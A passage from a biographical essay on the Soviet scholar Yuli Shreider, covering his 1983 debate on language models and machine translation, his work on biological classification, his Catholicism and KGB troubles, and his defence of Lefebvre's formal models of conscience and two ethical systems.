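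The disagreement over the Meaning–Text model was narrower. This model describes a language as a set of rules for turning representations of meaning into text and text back into meaning. Among other things, the rules cover which words usually go together, such as "heavy rain" but "strong tea" in English. Shreider found the model useful in practice but thought it gave a false picture of language, because it described normal usage and left out metaphor and other possibilities that speakers had yet to use. A poet can write that the rain walked across a field, and readers will understand, although no rule of usage pairs "rain" with "walk". Tseitin expected later models to handle metaphor.

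Neither Shreider nor Tseitin believed in the universal "language of meanings" that the model seemed to require. Shreider considered it an artificial language that linguists construct. Tseitin argued that people with different tasks and background knowledge would draw different structures from the same text, and that these would always be incomplete. This view is close to Shreider's thesaurus model, in which the effect of a text depends on its reader.

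### Translation and conversation

Shreider's sharpest warning was about machine translation. He wrote that it solved the problem of communication by forcing language into a norm and erasing national differences. He called this solution essentially inhuman and said that people should worry about it before it was too late. If they treated language as an instrument, he argued, it would become one, controlled by a machine civilization. He called the result "New-Speak", using the English word, after the language that the state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* designs to make dissent unthinkable. The novel was still banned in the Soviet Union at the time.

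He gave no example of how this would happen, but Leontyeva's answer to the same question makes the worry easier to understand. She argued that automation always loses something, so a translation program should discard information of little value and keep the substance, which was all that specialists needed. It could then express that substance in very simple language. This is sensible for a chemistry abstract, but in a novel it would remove much of what Shreider wanted to protect. Writers might also start to simplify their own sentences so that machines could translate them, and would then adopt the machine's norm as their own. Tseitin did not address this warning in his reply. He saw machine translation as a practical task in which people would sometimes accept poor quality.

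Shreider also said that a dialogue with a computer never takes place in natural language, because only people have a command of natural language. He thought formal grammars had taught researchers to move from natural language to a formalized fragment that imitates it. Some devices of the time worked this way. Tseitin described pocket translators that stored words and templates, letting a foreigner ask for one to five tickets for a train, bus or plane.

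Tseitin saw no limit in principle to conversation with computers. For the moment, he thought, ordinary language would only get in the way of experienced users, because the systems could do so little. The developers of one system, POET, had to deliberately make it worse before people could use it, and users of another, DISPUT, objected when its syntax improved.

Shreider's claim about conversation has not held up. Sevbo herself, in an essay she wrote at 92, describes using ChatGPT-5 as a writing assistant and companion (Sevbo-Beletskaya, *From the Akashic Chronicles to Artificial Intelligence (From Mythology to Technology)*). Shreider's worry about translation has held up better, at least for literature. *Mozhet li mashinnyi perevodchik perevodit' khudozhestvennyi tekst?* (Menshikova, 2026) reports that current systems translate scientific and technical texts with high accuracy but have difficulty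 with style, emotional nuance and cultural associations. This does not show that they are erasing differences between national languages.

Shreider feared that people would let machines reshape their language, which could happen even if every machine worked as its designers intended. Nobody in the 1983 exchange warned of machines escaping human control, the subject of many later warnings about AI. Hostile machines appear in it only in a joke by Tseitin, who wrote that he did not expect AI to turn up overnight in its full power and immediately start oppressing people and drinking their blood.

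## Why did he turn to the philosophy of science and to ethics?

Shreider came to philosophy partly through biology. The Russian biologist and philosopher A. A. Lyubishchev, who developed methods for classifying organisms, strongly influenced him. According to *Yuli (Julius) Schreider*, the parallel between naming a new group of organisms and forming a new concept led Shreider to the mathematics of relations, and so towards his work on resemblance.

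Another influence was his closest friend, Sergei Meyen, who studied fossil plants. Meyen pointed out that anyone who compares two organisms also compares their parts. For example, to compare a deer with a mole, a biologist has to match the deer's legs with the mole's, although deer use theirs to run and moles use theirs to dig. Meyen called a class of matching parts a meron. A class of whole organisms, such as deer or mammals, is a taxon.

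A meron can have different states. Legs, for example, are used for running in deer, digging in moles, swimming in seals and flying in bats. They can also have a zero state, as in snakes.

Shreider and Meyen called the general plan of a taxon its archetype. In *Yuli (Julius) Schreider*, Sharov explains it as a set of merons with the relations between them. Two parts are homologous if they match the same meron in the archetype. The more an archetype specifies, the fewer organisms fit it. "Has a backbone" fits fish, frogs and deer, but "has a backbone, has fur and produces milk" fits only mammals. If T(A) is the taxon of archetype A, the rule is that

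if A contains everything in B, then T(A) lies within T(B).

Shreider and Sharov called this the duality principle of classification. An archetype can also show which forms are possible, much as the periodic table does for chemical elements. Meyen used this approach for leaves, deriving some patterns of division by repeating or combining others.

Shreider's theory of majority structures helped classify organisms that fit an archetype only partly. Suppose a biologist sorts nine characteristics into three groups of three. A group counts as a match if most of its characteristics match, and the organism belongs to the taxon if most of the groups match. Four matching characteristics out of nine can therefore be enough, two in each of two groups. With 81 characteristics, grouped in threes at every stage, 16 can be enough. But the matches have to fall in the right groups, so the result depends on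 how the biologist arranged the characteristics.

### Resemblance or descent?

Many biologists hold that a natural classification must follow the evolutionary tree. Shreider and Meyen thought that deep resemblance in the whole body plan and its parts mattered just as much, even where it occasionally conflicted with descent.

Crocodiles illustrate the conflict. A crocodile looks much more like a lizard than a sparrow, but it shares a more recent common ancestor with the sparrow than with the lizard. So a classification by descent puts it closer to the sparrow, while one by overall body form would put it closer to the lizard.

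Shreider gave three arguments against relying on descent alone:

- Biologists often work out descent from the form of organisms in the first place.
- Other sciences, such as chemistry, classify things without a family tree.
- If there is life on other planets, some of it may resemble life on Earth closely enough to classify with it, although the two have no common ancestor.

The first argument has weakened since 1982. Sharov replies that biologists can now use molecular methods to establish relationships accurately without examining form. The other two arguments show that a classification need not follow descent, but they give no reason to classify organisms that do share ancestors by resemblance instead.

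Shreider himself called a classification natural if knowing an organism's group lets us predict its essential characteristics. Classifications based on descent often allow this too, because relatives inherit the same features. If we group crocodiles with birds, for example, we can correctly predict that crocodiles have a four-chambered heart, while lizards have a three-chambered one. But their resemblance to lizards is a better guide to their scales and cold blood. The better classification therefore depends on what we want to know, which is close to Sharov's view that different users need different classifications.

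Shreider disagreed with that view. He believed that a system has many descriptions but only one archetype, which is its essence. Sharov objects that this requires an observer, God, who grasps the essence of things, and suggests that Shreider needed such essences as a basis for both natural classification and ethics.

Shreider earned his doctorate in philosophy in 1981 with a broader thesis, "Gnoseological features of contemporary science in the light of system theory" ("gnoseological" means concerning the theory of knowledge). He returned to biology in *The Nature of Biological Knowledge* (1991).

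### Science and the circus

In 1979 Shreider gave a talk at the Soviet Academy's institute for the history of science and technology, comparing science with the circus. Corley recounts that Shreider had drawn up, half in jest, a list of features they shared: achievements matter more than official position, people have to work hard from an early age, and only professionals can take part.

The comparison with official position was clearly aimed at the importance of rank in the Soviet Union. It was also rather flattering to science, since the circus was highly regarded there. Shreider recalled that the audience welcomed the talk, partly as a joke about the solemnity of science studies and partly as a promising line of research. He agreed to write down the main points for possible publication.

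No Soviet publication would take the article. Shreider said this was because science was a sacred cow and the comparison indirectly touched Marxism, which claimed to be "the most scientific ideology in the world". If scientists resembled acrobats, calling an ideology scientific would no longer put it beyond question. Sharov's list of Shreider's publications dates "Science and Circus" to 1997, eighteen years after the talk.

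### Catholicism and the KGB

Shreider grew up in an atheist family. He remembered his shock as a child when people started knocking down the Orthodox church next to his school, and said he had felt the importance of Christianity "from the very start". The sources disagree on when he began to believe. Corley writes that he came to faith as a young adult, but according to another biographical account, he became interested in religion in 1960, in his early thirties. His childhood feeling may well have become a serious interest much later.

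In 1970 Shreider joined the Catholic Church. He was baptized in Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, because he feared reprisals in Moscow. In 1977 he became a lay member of the Dominicans, a Catholic order known for preaching and scholarship. Lay members follow the order's spiritual discipline while keeping their jobs and families. He had married Tatyana Ventsel in 1958, and they had a son and a daughter.

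He also belonged to a secret Catholic group that met in Moscow. When the authorities arrested its priest, Father Vladimir Nikiforov, in 1983, the KGB interrogated Shreider. According to Corley, he then lost the right to do research or publish, and VINITI moved him to its production department.

The other account attributes his demotion to the conversion and adds that the Communist Party expelled him. Both explanations could be true, since the arrest could have exposed a conversion he had kept quiet for thirteen years. But the same account says he became a professor of informatics in 1984, which is hard to reconcile with a demotion the year before. The publishing ban was probably not complete for long. Sharov lists a book on systems and evolution from 1984, though it may have gone to press before the ban, and VINITI published Shreider's survey of AI in 1990.

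Religious life became easier in the later years of Mikhail Gorbachev's rule. In 1989 Shreider left VINITI for the Academy's Institute for Information Transmission Problems, where he became chief research scholar. That August he helped found Spiritual Dialogue, a Catholic club in Moscow, and became its chairman. In June 1990 he joined a group of Polish pilgrims for an audience with Pope John Paul II.

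In 1991 he became professor of Christian ethics at the new St Thomas Aquinas College of Catholic Theology in Moscow. He also taught at St Andrew's, a theological institute with Orthodox roots. Corley dates both posts to 1991, but the other account dates the St Andrew's post to 1996.

Teaching at both institutions suited his view of Russian Catholics. He insisted that Catholics like him belonged to Russian culture and were "by no means fugitives from Orthodoxy", although many Russians regarded Catholicism as foreign.

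### Goals and values

In *Systems and Models* (1982), Shreider considered how values differ from goals. He published a book of lectures on ethics in the early 1990s. *The Values We Choose: The Meaning and Preconditions of Value Choice* came out in 1999, the year after his death.

A goal, in his sense, must be possible to reach and possible to miss, and there must be only one, so that everything else is a means to it. For example, someone who wants a new television saves money, compares prices, buys one and then moves on to something else.

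Something can look like pursuit of a goal without meeting these conditions. When light passes from air into glass, it bends so that it takes the quickest route between a point in the air and a point in the glass. But the second point is not its goal, because light cannot make a mistake, does not correct its course if someone turns the lamp, and may travel on past that point.

Shreider thought that people pursue goals less often than they suppose. For example, they watch television or make love without some further event in mind. When they do pursue a goal, the goal itself needs explaining. A court may only need to know that a murderer intended to kill, but to understand the murderer we have to ask why killing became the goal. Shreider held that only a system of values can explain this.

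Values leave a person freer than goals do, because someone with a fixed goal can choose only the means, while someone guided by values can also choose the goal. Values also apply to every step toward the goal. A failed attempt may therefore be worthwhile for what it teaches, as Shreider thought a proof that AI was impossible would be, and a good goal does not excuse bad means. On this view, a moral choice concerns both the goal and the means, and the same values govern both.

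This account explains why the end does not justify the means, but it does not establish which values are right. Two people could each act consistently on their values and still want opposite things.

### A model of conscience

Shreider approached moral choice more formally in *Human reflection and two systems of ethical consciousness* (1990). The article presents and defends a theory by Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet-born psychologist who worked in the United States. The theory concerns reflexive structures, which are formal models of a person who has an image of himself and perhaps of other people.

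In the simplest version, Lefebvre wrote a person's behaviour as a power, aᶻ, where a is the person's intention and z is his image of himself. Each is 1 if positive and 0 if negative, and a negative self-image means that he feels guilty.

| Intention (a) | Self-image (z) | Behaviour (aᶻ) |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1) | No guilt (1) | Good: 1¹ = 1 |
| Bad (0) | No guilt (1) | Bad: 0¹ = 0 |
| Good (1) | Guilt (0) | Good: 1⁰ = 1 |
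| Bad (0) | Guilt (0) | Good: 0⁰ = 1 |

The first three results follow ordinary arithmetic, which leaves 0⁰ undefined. Lefebvre set it to 1 because guilt stops a person from acting on a bad intention. For example, a man who wants to steal a wallet but feels guilty doesn't take it. Shreider compared this with the Gospel parable of the Pharisee and the tax collector, in which the man who humbles himself is exalted.

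A person can also have an image of how he judges himself. This adds another level, and the formula becomes

A = a₀^(a₁^a₂),

where a₀ is the intention, a₁ belongs to his image of himself, and a₂ is his idea of how he judges himself. There are eight combinations of zeros and ones. The four with a good intention all give A = 1. Of the four with a bad intention, only a₁ = 0 with a₂ = 1 does, because only then is the exponent 0. The outcome is therefore positive in five cases out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. Lefebvre called this share the status of the structure.

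He used it to predict how often people would call things good when they had no objective standard. Shreider reports that an experiment with pairs of coloured peas produced the predicted figure. The result supports the theory only weakly, because a general preference for positive answers could also give a figure above half.

The extra level creates a puzzle about repentance. A man with bad impulses who recognizes that he is a sinner is freed from sin. But if he then sees himself as a repentant sinner, he no longer feels guilty, and he is a sinner again. If he recognizes this too, the cycle repeats. Shreider compared this with the liar paradox, in which the sentence "this sentence is false" is true if it is false and false if it is true.

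Lefebvre avoided the endless cycle by stopping at the second level of self-reflection. He believed the mind works out these first levels automatically, as if it had a built-in "reflexive computer". In an earlier article with N. L. Muskhelishvili, Shreider had offered a religious answer: recognizing a sin does not remove it here and now, but opens the possibility of liberation in another dimension of being.

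Shreider thought that free will begins where the automatic process ends. Judging oneself at higher levels takes conscious effort, and he held that no psychological mechanism could describe it. The model could therefore predict how often people make positive judgements, but not what someone would decide after serious reflection. He did not prove that a mechanism must fail at the higher levels, and the formula can be extended to any number of levels.

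### Two ethical systems

Lefebvre illustrated his main theory with a story about two toy castles, each threatened by a dragon. A paper man from one castle goes out unarmed and offers the dragon his friendship. A paper man from the other attacks with a tiny sword, and both men burn. Each castle honours its own man as a hero and considers the other a coward, either for not taking up a sword or for not daring to go without one. Lefebvre saw no rational reason to prefer either opinion.

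He traced the disagreement to how people judge a combination of good and bad, such as a lie that saves an innocent person. Any rule for this should treat the two parts alike, and improving one part should never make the whole worse. Apart from rules that always give the same answer, the only ones that meet both conditions are logical multiplication, where 1 · 0 = 0, and logical addition, where 1 + 0 = 1 (and 1 + 1 is also 1).

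| | First ethical system | Second ethical system |
|---|---|---|
| Joining good and bad | Bad (1 · 0 = 0) | Good (1 + 0 = 1) |
| Separating good from bad | Good (1 + 0 = 1) | Bad (1 · 0 = 0) |
| Favoured response to an opponent | Compromise | Confrontation |

The last row is surprising because people who refuse to mix good with evil are the ones who compromise. This result follows from how a person sees himself alongside a partner. His self-image now has the form a₁^(a₂ ∗ b₂), where b₂ stands for the partner and ∗ is one of the two operations. With multiplication, the self-image is negative in only one case out of eight (a₁ = 0, a₂ = b₂ = 1), so its status is 7/8. With addition, it is negative in three cases, so its status is 5/8.

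Shreider assumed that a decent person tries to improve his self-image, and so chooses multiplication. In the first system multiplication means joining, so the person thinks better of himself when he compromises. In the second it means separating, so he thinks better of himself when he confronts his opponent.

But multiplication makes the situation as a whole look worse. The person's image of it has a status of 49/64 with multiplication and 55/64 with addition. Someone who cared more about seeing a good situation than about seeing a good self would choose addition, and the predictions would reverse. Shreider gave both figures and thought that choosing multiplication expressed a very important idea, that the person suffers more from a bad situation but feels better about himself. The model does not explain why a decent person should prefer this.

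Lefebvre believed that the first system dominated in the United States and the second in the Soviet Union. He and Victorina Lefebvre surveyed Americans and recent Soviet emigrants. They asked whether a doctor should hide a cancer diagnosis to spare a patient suffering, whether a court should exceed the legal penalty to deter others, whether one should lie in court to save an innocent person, and whether one should help a friend cheat in an exam. Most Americans rejected these uses of bad means for good ends, while most of the emigrants accepted them.

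Other groups answered questions about conflict, including one about a rescue commander who refuses to negotiate with hijackers. Most of the Americans favoured compromise, while most of the Soviet respondents favoured the uncompromising person. Shreider found the emigrants' answers especially significant because they did not think of themselves as truly Soviet. He concluded that the difference lay deep in the personality.

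Some of the answers have a simpler explanation. A person who has lived under courts that convict the innocent has a practical reason to approve of lying to save an innocent person. He might answer differently about a court he trusted, even if his ethical system stayed the same.

Shreider departed from Lefebvre's parable by insisting that the two systems were not equally good. He argued that a society dominated by the second system ends in catastrophe, and quoted Lefebvre at length to explain why. People who cannot compromise without losing self-respect cannot settle a conflict in a way that preserves the dignity of both sides. One side must win, or the authorities must impose order. In the 1930s, Lefebvre wrote, the Soviet authorities did so by destroying or breaking the people who would not submit. Interrogators invented charges and testimony, but they tortured prisoners to obtain genuine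 signatures on confessions, because signing turned a hero into a submissive person.

Shreider, whose father was a victim of the 1937 purges, added that such a society ends up run by people who are immoral even by its own standards.

This argument rests on history, and the algebra does not independently support it, because the formulas give both systems the same status. Lefebvre offered the link with mass killing as a hypothesis. Shreider also accepted that the model needs some outside way of telling good from bad before it can assign ones and zeros.

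Sharov disagreed with Shreider about whether people needed a single ethics. He thought that different ethical systems compete for people's minds and can coexist in different communities. A system that cannot settle conflicts peacefully may be poorly suited to coexistence, so the argument about catastrophe counts against such a system, but it does not show that only one of the others is right.

By 1990 Shreider was glad to find Lefebvre's picture of Soviet–American relations largely out of date, because Soviet leaders had begun to seek compromise abroad and consensus at home. He kept working on the mathematics. *Formal Models of Reflexive Structures* (1999) was received by its journal on 24 April 1998, exactly four months before he died in Moscow.
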